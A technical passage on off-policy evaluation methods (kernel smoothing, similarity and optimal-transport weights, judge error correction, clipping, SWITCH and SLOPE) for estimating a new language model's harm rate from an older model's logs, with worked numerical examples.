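$$\hat V=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{d(x_i)-a_i}{h}\right)\frac{y_i}{f(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

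Here $d(x_i)$ is the new rule's dose, $a_i$ is the logged dose, and $f$ is the old policy's probability density at the logged dose. The bandwidth $h$ sets how far the logged dose can be from the new rule's dose and still count. One common kernel is $K(u)=\tfrac34(1-u^2)$ for $u$ between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. If the new rule's dose is 35 mg a week and $h$ is 5 mg, a logged dose of 36 mg has a kernel value of 0.72, 39 mg has 0.27, and 41 mg has 0.

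Kallus and Zhou show that the bias grows with the square of the bandwidth $h$ and with the curvature of the relationship between dose and outcome. If harm rises in a straight line, the errors from logs above and below the target dose cancel out. Their case study is warfarin, a blood thinner. Too little risks clots and too much risks bleeding, so logs on both sides of the right dose raise the estimate of harm. Suppose harm is 1% at the right dose and rises along a parabola to 2% at 5 mg above or below it. The average estimate is 1.2% with a bandwidth of 5 mg and 1.8% with a bandwidth of 10 mg.

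The wider bandwidth halves the variance, which is proportional to $1/(nh)$. The bandwidth that best balances bias and variance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it requires 32 times as much data. *Data-Driven Policy Learning for Continuous Treatments* (2024) gives the bias more generally as order $h^r$, where $r$ measures how smooth the relationship is. A drug that becomes toxic abruptly therefore needs a narrower bandwidth than the $h^2$ rule suggests.

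The same tradeoff is much worse in several dimensions. Halving the bandwidth keeps about half of the nearby logs with one dimension, but only one in 17 million with 24. The variance is proportional to $1/(nh^D)$ for $D$ dimensions, and the typical error at the best bandwidth shrinks like $n^{-2/(D+4)}$. Halving that error takes about 6 times as much data in one dimension, 128 times in 10, and 16,000 times in 24.

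Even at the best bandwidth, squared bias makes up more of the mean squared error as the number of dimensions $D$ increases. Minimising the error makes squared bias $D/4$ times the variance, so squared bias is 20% of the error in one dimension and 86% in 24. *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies* (2024) addresses this problem by learning a distance measure that reduces the bias. The measure stretches the directions in which the outcome changes quickly, so that logs far away in those directions count less.

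### From doses to text

Text has no natural unit of distance, so researchers use an embedding model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is often about a thousand numbers long. The model is designed to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers, so the distance between two embeddings serves as the distance between the answers.

An embedding can replace the response type, under the same assumption that it captures everything about an answer that affects the outcome. Lee and colleagues propose multiplying their classifier's weight by a kernel that compares each logged answer with one sampled from the new model. If the new model samples its answers, this multiplication counts its answer probabilities twice, once in the weight and once in the chance of a close match. In the running example, a kernel that accepted only answers of the same type would make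 the self-normalised estimate 0.86% instead of 2.4%. Their consistency results cover the version without the kernel.

A safer way to use similarity is to smooth both models' probabilities before dividing them. Sachdeva, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Policy Convolution*, use the weight

$$w(x,a)=\frac{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid x)\,s(a,a')}{\sum_{a'}\pi_0(a'\mid x)\,s(a,a')},$$

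where $s(a,a')$ is the similarity of two actions. It can fall smoothly with distance, or it can be constant within a fixed radius, among a fixed number of nearest neighbours or within a branch of a tree of related actions. They also let the amount of smoothing differ between the two policies, which improved their results.

Their smallest example has four actions with rewards of 5, 10, 15 and 20. The new policy's true value is 17 and the old policy's is 13. Each estimate uses 10 logs, and the figures come from 50,000 repetitions.

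| Smoothing | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Within pairs of similar actions | 4.6 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Across all four actions | 16 | 2.6 | 18.6 |

Smoothing across all four actions makes every weight 1, so the estimate averages 13, the old policy's value. Moderate smoothing did best in this example because there were only 10 logs. In larger simulations and benchmark tests, Sachdeva and colleagues report mean squared errors up to five or six orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods, with the biggest gains when there were many actions or the policies were very different.

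*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of weight to sentences. The numerator is the logged sentence's average similarity to sentences from the new policy, and the denominator is its average similarity to sentences from the old one. A developer can estimate both averages by sampling, so they don't need the probability of any text. Overlap only requires that the old model could have written something similar to what the new one might write.

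As with response types, bias comes mainly from differences in harm among answers that count as similar. In the running example, suppose the kernel treats a guarded answer as one tenth of a match for full help. The weight for full help falls from 10 to (0.10 + 0.04)/(0.01 + 0.019), or 4.8, and the estimated harm rate falls from 2.4% to 1.4%. The drop is this large because the logs contain 19 guarded answers for every full one, so even at one tenth of a match, guarded answers make up about two thirds of the denominator.

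Kiyohara and colleagues tested their method on choosing prompts, not on evaluating a model. They used 1,000 candidate prompts for writing film descriptions, 50,000 logs, and user reactions simulated by a model trained on film ratings. The prompt policies their method learned improved on unprompted descriptions by about five times as much as the policies other methods learned. They also found that a neural network estimated the denominator more stably than direct sampling did, partly because it avoided very small values. For instance, it might estimate a true value of 0.00001 as 0.0001. This reduces variance, but it also makes the weight a tenth of what it should be for answers that the old model rarely gave.

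Kernels can also compare requests instead of answers. In *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) divide each weight by the average weight among similar requests. Across 10 datasets, this usually beat ordinary self-normalisation when the estimated old policy was wrong and matched it when the old policy was known, but it did worse when outcomes were continuous. The method doesn't help with answers that don't match. It also forces the average weight among similar requests towards 1, which would hide local gaps in coverage.

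### Correcting a judge with old labels

The methods so far use only the old labels. A developer can also run the new model on the same requests and have a judge predict the chance of harm, $\hat h$, for each new answer. Old answers with known outcomes then show how wrong the judge tends to be. Several estimators have the form

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat h(x_j,\tilde a_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\big(y_i-\hat h(x_i,a_i)\big),$$

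where the first sum covers $N$ new answers $\tilde a_j$ and the second covers $n$ labelled old ones. Leaving out the second sum gives the direct method, which trusts the judge completely. Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives the prediction-powered estimator, which assumes that the judge makes the same average error on both models' answers. Using importance weights gives the doubly robust estimator.

Suppose the judge in the running example correctly predicts no harm from refusals and 1% from guarded help, but predicts 10% from full help when the truth is 20%. The judge's average prediction for the new model's answers is 1.4%. On the old answers, the judge underestimates harm by only 0.1 percentage points on average because full help is rare, so the prediction-powered estimate is 1.5%. The doubly robust estimator gives errors on full help a weight of 10, so its correction is 1 percentage point and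 its estimate is 2.4%.

Bhargava and colleagues prove that the doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the predictions or the importance weights are right. In their simulations on ranked lists of responses, it beat both the direct method and ordinary importance weighting. They reduced the variance further by ignoring the order of the responses in a list when calculating weights. This also makes the match coarser, but it introduces no bias because in their model a person's preferences depend only on which responses the list contains.

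For harm that happens later, the judge adds little precision. With the judge above and plenty of new answers, the standard error is 0.42 percentage points, compared with 0.46 for ordinary weighting. A judge that gave the exact risk of every type of answer would lower it only to 0.41, because even exact risks can't identify which 20 of the 100 users who received full help would come to harm.

The correction also requires usable weights. Adding old logs to fresh responses didn't improve rankings in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, where the weights applied to exact text. Kallus and Zhou instead combine predictions with a kernel. Unlike Si and colleagues, they subtract the prediction for the dose the patient received, so good predictions remove the bias.

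### Moving weight to the nearest answers

Xiang and colleagues' method, OTROPE, corrects the judge with weights based on similarity. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. A developer would apply it in these steps:

1. Collect labelled answers from the old model and unlabelled answers from the new one.
2. Have the judge score all of them.
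3. Embed each request together with its answer, and calculate the distance between every old pair and every new pair.
4. Choose weights for the old answers that make their distribution as close as possible to that of the new answers.
5. Multiply the judge's error on each old answer by its weight, and add the total to the average judge score for the new answers.

The fourth step solves

$$\min_{w,\Gamma}\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,\lVert e(z_i)-e(\tilde z_j)\rVert,\qquad \sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1N,\quad \sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=w_i,$$

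where $e(z_i)$ is the embedding of an old request and answer, $e(\tilde z_j)$ is that of a new one, and $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight that moves between them. These weights sum to 1, so they take the place of $w_i/n$ in the earlier formula.

The weights $w$ can take any values that add up to 1, so in the exact solution each new answer's whole share of weight goes to the nearest old answer. OTROPE then amounts to adding the judge's error on that old answer to the new answer's score. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term that spreads each share over several old answers and makes the calculation faster.

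If the embedding separates the three types of answer in the running example, the 10% of the weight that comes from the new model's full answers goes to the 100 logged full answers. Each gets 0.001 on average, which is the importance weight of 10 divided by 10,000. So the method can recover the right weights without using any probabilities.

If the old model had never given full help, each new full answer would still have a nearest neighbour, probably a guarded answer. The method would then apply the judge's error on guarded help, which is zero for the judge above, and the estimate would be 1.4%. That is better than the 0.4% from importance weights alone, but the improvement comes entirely from the judge. The weights would still sum to 1, so checking their average would not reveal that the old logs lack full answers.

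### What the guarantee requires

Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value under two main assumptions. One is overlap in the embedding space, so that with enough data there is an old answer arbitrarily close to any new one. The other is smoothness, meaning that the judge's error depends only on the embedding and changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. With a further condition on how densely the old answers fill the space, the error shrinks at the rate

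$$N^{-1/2}+n^{-1/d_0}+N^{-1/d},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding and $d_0$ is the number along which the old answers effectively vary.

Xiang and colleagues estimate $d_0$ at 24 to 29 in their data. With 1,600 labels and $d_0=24$, the middle term is 0.74, and 1.6 million labels would reduce it only to 0.55. Their embeddings have 128 dimensions after compression, so the last term is about 0.95 with 1,000 new answers. Unknown constants multiply these terms, so their values aren't predictions of the error, but they do mean that the theorem provides little reassurance at realistic sample sizes.

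The method's second guarantee is that the estimate converges to the true harm rate, whatever the weights, if the judge's largest error on any answer shrinks to zero. This condition is hard to meet when harm is rare, because a judge can be right on almost every answer and still miss the harmful ones.

Xiang and colleagues simulated new answers that moved away from the old ones, shifting the new outcomes by 2, 4 or 6 units, and used a predictor that could not detect the shift. With 1,000 labels, OTROPE's average error was 0.24, 1.04 and 2.88, or about 12%, 26% and 48% of the shift. The prediction-powered estimator missed essentially all of the shift each time. OTROPE missed a growing share as the policies moved apart because the nearest old answers lay increasingly to one side of the new ones. The test was also favourable to OTROPE, because the embedding consisted of exactly the two quantities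 that determined the outcome.

### Tests on human preferences

Xiang and colleagues also tested the method on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of model responses with human preference labels, and on Chatbot Arena. The outcome was whether people preferred a model's answer to an opponent's, so the tests estimated win rates, not harm rates. The true win rates ranged from 0.607 to 0.870.

For RewardBench 2, the old answers came from Llama and Qwen models, and the new ones came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, either alone or mixed with human-written answers. For Chatbot Arena, the old model was Koala 13B, and the new ones were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Five small language models acted as judges, and a trained network combined their verdicts. This table gives each method's average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1.

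| Method | Claude and humans | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned (PPI++) | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.301 | 0.196 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| One large judge, uncorrected | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

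OTROPE had the lowest error in every column, and it did again when the judges decided by majority vote. Importance sampling did badly even though it used a classifier to estimate its weights instead of multiplying token probabilities.

PPI++ starts from the old model's average label and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's scores for the two models. It uses the fraction that would give the most precise estimate if both sets of answers came from the same model. With 1,600 labelled answers and 998 new ones from GPT-4, its formula divides that fraction by 2.6. The estimate therefore stays close to the old model's win rate, which probably explains the large errors on Chatbot Arena.

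Xiang and colleagues ran an ablation on the mixture of Claude and human answers, removing one part of the method at a time to see how much each contributed. The similarity weights alone, applied directly to the old labels, had errors of 0.24 to 0.27, about the same as ordinary importance sampling. The judges alone had errors of 0.25 to 0.30. With 1,600 labels, the weights and judges together had an error of about 0.07. Xiang and colleagues explain that the judge captures most of the variation in the labels, leaving errors that change more gradually from one answer to the next.

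RewardBench 2 was a hard test for similarity weights because the old answers covered the new ones poorly. Xiang and colleagues compared each new answer's distance to the nearest old answer with its distance to the nearest other new answer. On RewardBench 2, the first distance was more than twice the second for 94% of new answers. On Chatbot Arena, the two distances were about equal, at 0.86 and 0.87, and the first was never more than twice the second. A developer can run this check without labels, but a ratio near 1 only means that old answers are about as close to the new ones as the new ones are to each other, which may not be very close.

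The results also depend on settings that a developer would have to choose without knowing the right answer. When Xiang and colleagues compressed the embeddings to 64 dimensions instead of 128, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.010 to 0.076, only slightly better than the prediction-powered estimator's 0.080. Replacing the embedding model with simple word counts made much less difference in most cases. Each test was repeated 10 times, but every repetition on Chatbot Arena used 1,600 of the same 1,615 labelled comparisons, so the repetitions are weak evidence of how the method would do on new data.

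Even the smallest error in the table is too large for estimating most harm rates. An error of 0.010 is one percentage point, which barely matters for a win rate of 61% but is more than twice the old model's harm rate of 0.39% in the running example.

### Similar text with different harm

Smoothness is a more doubtful assumption for harm than for preferences. Two answers about a painkiller might be identical except that one gives the daily limit as 4 grams and the other as 14, or that one omits a one-sentence warning against taking the drug with alcohol. An embedding that summarises meaning will probably place either pair close together, since their content is nearly the same.

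The proof uses a bound that makes the problem concrete. Let $L$ be the most that the judge's error can change per unit of distance, and let $W$ be the average distance that the weight has to move. Apart from sampling error,

$$|\text{error in the correction}|\le L\,W.$$

Suppose the two painkiller answers are 0.05 apart, and 1% of users come to harm after the first and 21% after the second. A judge that overlooks the number predicts 1% for both. Its error is 0 on the first answer and 0.20 on the second, so $L$ is at least 0.20/0.05, or 4. With $L = 4$, an average distance of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.4, or 40 percentage points. Guaranteeing an error below half a percentage point would require an average distance under 0.00125. On Chatbot Arena, the typical distance to the nearest old answer was about 0.86, so with the same $L$ the bound would exceed 100 percentage points.

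This is a worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller. If both models sometimes write 14 grams, and equally often, some new answers with the right dose will have a neighbour with the wrong one and vice versa, so the mistakes will roughly cancel.

They don't cancel if retraining has changed the detail. Suppose the old model always included the alcohol warning and the new model never does, and the omission raises the harm rate for guarded help from 1% to 5%. The true overall harm rate in the running example then rises from 2.4% to 4.0%. Every guarded answer from the new model still has a close neighbour among the old ones, but all those neighbours contain the warning. If the judge also ignores the omission, the estimate stays at 2.4%, and the distance check shows excellent coverage.

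An advantage of OTROPE is that only the judge's error has to be smooth, not harm itself. A judge that reads the dose correctly can predict very different risks for two nearly identical answers, which may leave little error to correct. For dangers that a developer can list in advance, the judge can check each answer for them, or the analyst can match on the dose and the presence of a warning as separate features. Learning a better distance measure from the outcomes is harder, because the running example has only 39 harmful logs.

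### False positives and rare harm

A judge can also give a yes-or-no verdict, which a developer might simply count. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes how errors affect such a count. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of truly harmful answers it flags, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of harmless answers it passes. If the true rate is $\theta$, the measured rate is

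$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 0.5% of harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.09% + 0.4995%, or about 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate. About 85% of the flagged answers are harmless. If a new model doubled the true rate to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise only to 0.68%, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

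Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for language model judges:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

With the exact error rates, this recovers 0.1%. But a developer has to estimate those rates from human labels. If the developer estimates the false positive rate as 0.4% instead of the true 0.5%, the corrected harm rate is 0.21%. If the developer estimates it as 0.6%, the corrected harm rate is slightly below zero.

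Checking 1,000 harmless answers by hand would find about five false positives, give or take two. The resulting standard error in the harm rate is about 0.25 percentage points, two and a half times the rate. Reducing it to 0.02 points would require hand-checking about 155,000 answers. For harm that a person can see in the text, labelling 25,000 random answers from the new model would give the same precision without a judge.

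The correction therefore saves labour only if the developer can reuse the judge's error rates for many models. Fiedler shows that this is risky. In one test, two judges graded answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured judge quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other scored 0.18 and 0.53. Reusing the judge error rates measured on one model for the other produced a comparison that favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

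The same thing can happen with a much better judge when the harm is rare. The judge in the example above scores 0.895 on Fiedler's measure. Suppose the new model discusses sensitive subjects more openly, so the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless answers instead of 0.5%. If the true harm rate is still 0.1%, the judge flags 1.09% of answers, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 0.66%, more than six times the true rate.

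A judge that misses nearly everything causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a production transaction system whose judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever error rates the analyst enters.

Correcting with weighted old labels, as OTROPE does, doesn't assume the same error rate for every kind of answer, but it needs enough labels to measure those errors. With 1,600 old labels and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the correction would be based on about eight false positives. Even with equal weights, its standard error would be 0.18 percentage points, almost twice the 0.1% harm rate. Uneven weights would make the standard error larger.

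## Choosing how far to relax the weights

Soft matching is one of several ways to stop a few large weights from dominating an estimate. Older methods keep the strict definition of a match and change the importance weight $w$ directly. As with soft matching, the user has to choose how much bias to accept in exchange for less variance.

### Clipping, shrinkage and SWITCH

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap $M$ with the cap. A harsher version drops those logs altogether, and shrinkage reduces all weights smoothly:

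$$w_{\text{clip}}=\min(w,M),\qquad w_{\text{drop}}=w\,\mathbb{1}\{w\le M\},\qquad w_{\text{shrink}}=\frac{\lambda w}{w^2+\lambda}.$$

In *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage*, Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2019) derive clipping and shrinkage by minimising upper bounds on the mean squared error. Clipping comes from a bound that holds however well or badly a model predicts the outcomes, and shrinkage comes from one that depends on the quality of the predictions.

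A cap of 5 lowers the weight of a full answer in the running example from 10 to 5. The 19 harmful guarded answers still contribute 40 to the weighted sum, but the 20 harmful full answers contribute 100 instead of 200. The estimate is therefore 140/10,000, or 1.4%.

| Method | Weight of full help | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 10 | 2.4% | 0.46 |
| Clipping at 5 | 5 | 1.4% | 0.24 |
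| Dropping weights above 5 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| Shrinkage with λ = 100 | 5 | 1.4% | 0.24 |

Clipping at 5 halves the standard error but adds a bias of one percentage point, so the mean squared error is five times as large. Shrinkage gives much the same result here, but it pushes extreme weights towards zero instead of capping them. The shrunken weight peaks at $w=\sqrt\lambda$ and then falls, so with $\lambda=100$ a log with a weight of 10,000 would count as 0.01. This makes sense only if a prediction takes the log's place.

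Su and colleagues provide one by using the reduced weights in the doubly robust estimator. The bias is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\hat w-w)(y-\hat h)\big],$$

where $\hat w$ is the reduced weight and $\hat h$ is the predicted chance of harm. With the judge from the previous section, which predicts 10% harm from full help when the truth is 20%, clipping at 5 gives 1.9%.

SWITCH, which Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) introduced in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, relies on the predictions entirely wherever the weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

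$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[w_iy_i\,\mathbb{1}\{w_i\le\tau\}+\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat h(x_i,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{w(x_i,a)>\tau\}\Big].$$

With $\tau=5$, the estimate is 0.4% plus a tenth of the harm rate the judge predicts for full help. That gives 1.4% with the judge above, 2.4% with a perfect judge, and 3.4% with a judge that predicts 30%. The 20 harmful full answers affect the estimate only if they were used to train the judge. In tests on 10 classification datasets, a version of SWITCH that used the doubly robust estimator for small weights did better overall than clipping, dropping or the doubly robust estimator alone.

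These methods help mainly when some weights are extreme. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, found no benefit from clipping when the simulated old policy gave every action a probability of at least 2%, which kept all weights below 50. When the minimum probability was 0.5%, clipping reduced the median error from 0.111 to 0.090. The doubly robust estimator's error was about 0.04 either way.

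### Why clipping hides harm

Clipping, dropping and shrinkage never increase a weight, and a harm label is never negative. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat w\,y]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,y]\;\le\;V(\pi).$$

The second step is an equality if overlap holds. If overlap fails, the ordinary estimate misses some of the new model's harm, and reducing the weights can only lower the estimate further. So without renormalisation, these methods underestimate harm or are at best unbiased, whether the new model is safer or more dangerous than the old one.

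Blending, by contrast, pulls the estimate towards the old model's harm rate, so it understates harm only when the new model is worse. In that case, both approaches bias the estimate downwards and give developers false reassurance.

Renormalising the clipped weights makes the direction of the bias unpredictable. In the running example, the weights average 0.95 after clipping, so dividing by 0.95 raises the estimate only from 1.4% to 1.47%. If the logs whose weights were clipped had all been harmless, renormalising would have made the estimate too high.

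Clipping can also distort comparisons between models. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* shows this for rewards in a 2026 simulation with 100 candidate policies. The clipped estimate was highest for the candidate closest to the old policy, because the others lost more of their weight. With harm labels, the same loss of weight makes the models that differ most from the old one look safest.

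Some papers call such methods "pessimistic", which can be misleading here. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) scores outcomes between −1 and 0, where −1 is best. Reducing the weights moves the average towards 0, which makes a policy look worse than it is. With harm labels of 0 and 1, the same shift makes the policy look better than it is, because 0 means no harm.

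To err on the side of caution, a developer can apply the reduced weights to the harmless outcomes and subtract the result from 1:

$$\hat V_{\text{upper}}=1-\frac1n\sum_i\hat w_i(1-y_i)=\frac1n\sum_i\hat w_iy_i+\Big(1-\frac1n\sum_i\hat w_i\Big).$$

The last term is the missing weight, and this formula treats all of it as harmful. With a cap of 5, the missing weight is 5%, so the lower and upper estimates are 1.4% and 6.4%. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) derives the same kind of range for dropped weights and shows that it remains valid without overlap, after allowing for sampling error.

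The gap between the two estimates measures the error from poor coverage, and the standard error measures the error from having too few logs. If the developer drops every weight above 5, the gap is 10 percentage points and the standard error is 0.09, so collecting more of the same logs would hardly help.

Sakhi and colleagues provide an upper limit that includes sampling error. Applied to harmless outcomes, it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

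$$V(\pi)\le1-\frac1\lambda\left[\exp\!\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+\lambda w_i(1-y_i)\big)-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)-1\right].$$

The logarithm limits the influence of large weights without a sharp cutoff. If the developer fixes $\lambda$ at 0.025 in advance, the 95% upper limit in the running example is 4.7%. If the old model had never given full help, the limit would be 12%, while the ordinary estimate would be 0.4% with a small standard error.

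### Choosing the setting from the data

The ideal setting minimises the mean squared error, but this can't be calculated directly because the bias depends on the unknown harm rate. Wang and colleagues instead add the estimated variance to the square of the largest bias that the outcome predictions could cause, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. In the running example, switching at 5 could cause a bias of up to 10 percentage points, because full help makes up 10% of the new model's answers. The procedure would therefore switch only if there were fewer than 20 logs, and would otherwise keep the ordinary weights.

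Estimating the bias from the logs is less conservative. For clipping, the obvious estimate is the difference between the ordinary and clipped results. Suppose $k$ harmful logs have the same large weight $w$, and clipping affects no other harmful logs. The estimated mean squared error is then approximately

$$\frac{k^2(w-M)^2}{n^2}+\frac{kM^2}{n^2}+\text{a constant},$$

which is lowest at

$$M=\frac{k}{k+1}\,w.$$

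With 20 harmful full answers, the chosen cap is about 9.5, which reduces the mean squared error by about 5%. With only one harmful full answer, the chosen cap halves that answer's weight. With none, the estimated bias is zero, so the procedure does not penalize a low cap.

That last case is common when the dangerous answer is rare. In the earlier example, the old model gave full help once in 100,000 requests, so most sets of logs contain no full answer. With such logs, every cap above 2.1 would give an estimate of 0.4% and an estimated bias of zero. Bootstrap compatibility windowing has the same weakness, because resampling cannot produce a kind of harm that the logs don't contain.

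Across 108 test conditions, Su and colleagues found that using the bias estimated from the data was more robust than adding a safety margin to it. But in a separate test on ranked lists, the best setting in hindsight did far better than the one their procedure chose.

Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, avoid estimating the bias. They point out that ordinary cross-validation doesn't solve the problem, because estimating a method's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem. Their procedure, SLOPE, works as follows:

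1. Order the settings from the least biased to the most biased.
2. Give each estimate an interval extending twice its margin of error in both directions.
3. Choose the most relaxed setting for which all the intervals so far still share at least one value.

SLOPE assumes that the margins of error are valid. It also assumes that as the settings are relaxed, the bias never falls and the margins shrink, but not too quickly. In simulations with continuous actions, it performed nearly as well as the best bandwidth chosen in hindsight.

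The running example shows how SLOPE can fail when harm is rare. Suppose the developer considers caps of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1, using ordinary 95% margins. The interval for a cap of 10 runs from 0.61% to 4.19%, and the interval for a cap of 1 runs from 0.15% to 0.63%. All four intervals include the values from 0.61% to 0.63%, so SLOPE chooses a cap of 1. The resulting estimate is 0.39%, which equals the old model's harm rate.

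This doesn't contradict SLOPE's guarantee, which only limits the error to a multiple of the best available bound. Here that multiple is about 20, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 18 percentage points. The strict estimate is too imprecise to rule out even a very biased alternative.

Another approach is to set the cap without looking at the outcomes. *PERRY* (2025) follows an earlier result by Ionides and uses a cap of $\sqrt n$, which keeps the estimate consistent as the data grow. With 10,000 logs the cap is 100, which changes nothing in the running example. In the example where one harmful full answer has a weight of 10,000, the cap lowers the estimate from 100.4% to 1.4%, which is closer to the true 2.4% but still too low.

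A developer with logs from two earlier models could also test which setting best predicts one model's known harm rate from the other's logs. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) describes a method of this kind and notes its main limitation, which is that the best setting for one model may not be best for another.

### Reporting the whole curve

Since the data may not identify a good setting, a developer should report the estimate at settings from strict to heavily relaxed weights. The table does this for clipping, first for the running example and then for the version in which the old model never gave full help. "Upper" is the estimate if all missing weight is counted as harmful. The figures exclude sampling error.

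| Cap | Average weight | Estimate | Upper | Average weight, no full help | Estimate, no full help | Upper, no full help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.90 | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.4% | 6.4% | 0.90 | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 2.5 | 0.925 | 0.9% | 8.4% | 0.90 | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.39% | 30.4% | 0.69 | 0.19% | 31.2% |

In the running example, the estimate drops as soon as the cap falls below 10, which shows that most of the estimated harm comes from heavily weighted logs. The developer should count those logs and examine each one. The steep drop is not a reason to prefer the lower estimates.

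A flat curve of the estimate against the cap is reassuring only if the average weight before clipping is close to 1 and the logs contain enough of the dangerous answers. When the logs lack some of the answers the new model can give, the estimate still stays at 0.4% for every cap from 10 to 2.5, but the average weight of 0.90 shows the gap.

For blended weights, the curve is always a straight line from the ordinary estimate to the old harm rate, so it gives no information beyond those two numbers. Varying a kernel's bandwidth is more informative, because if the estimate changes as more distant answers count as matches, those answers probably differ in how harmful they are.

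If the release decision depends on which point on the curve the developer chooses, the logs are not enough to settle it. The developer should also fix the range and the release limit before seeing the estimates, to avoid choosing a setting because it gives the desired result.

### Changing the question

Some methods deal with poor overlap by estimating the harm rate of a different policy or on a different set of requests. These estimates can be accurate, but they don't measure the new model's harm rate on all its traffic.

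The running example treats all requests alike, so a second example is more useful. Half of the requests are ordinary. The old model helped with 50% of them, and helping leads to harm 1% of the time. The other half are risky. The old model helped with only 1% of those, and helping leads to harm 20% of the time. Refusals are harmless, and the new model always helps, so its harm rate is 10.5%.

| Method | Harm rate that it estimates | Value |
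|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | New model, all requests | 10.5% |
| Trimming | New model, ordinary requests only | 1.0% |
| Overlap weights | New model, mostly requests where the old model was undecided | 1.7% |
| Incremental, odds × 10 | Old model made more willing to help, all requests | 1.4% |
| Incremental, odds × 100 | Old model made much more willing to help, all requests | 5.5% |

Trimming removes requests for which the old model was unlikely to give the new model's answer. In this example, a cutoff of 5% removes every risky request. Li, Resa and Zubizarreta (2025) note in *Adaptive Orthogonalization for Stable Estimation of the Effects of Time-Varying Treatments* that the results of trimming depend heavily on the cutoff. For a safety evaluation, the removed requests may be the most important ones, since the old model may have refused them as dangerous. Developers who trim should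 report what share of requests they removed and what those requests were about.

Overlap weights reduce the influence of such requests gradually. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) weights each case by the probability that it would have received the other treatment. If the old model helped with probability $e(x)$, a helped request gets a weight of $1-e(x)$ and a refused one gets $e(x)$. No weight exceeds 1, and each kind of request counts in proportion to $e(x)(1-e(x))$. In the example, an ordinary request counts about 25 times as much as a risky one. This weighting suits a medical study of patients for whom doctors could reasonably choose either treatment, but a released model has to respond to every request.

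Incremental interventions keep all the requests but change the policy. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies the odds of treatment by a chosen number $\delta$. Applied to a model's probability of helping, this gives

$$q(x)=\frac{\delta\,e(x)}{\delta\,e(x)+1-e(x)}.$$

With $\delta=10$, the model helps with 91% of ordinary requests and 9% of risky ones. When $\delta$ is above 1, no weight can exceed $\delta$. The method needs no overlap condition because a probability of zero stays zero. If the old model never helped with some requests, the policy under study never helps with them either, so the estimate contains no information about what would happen if the new model did help with them.

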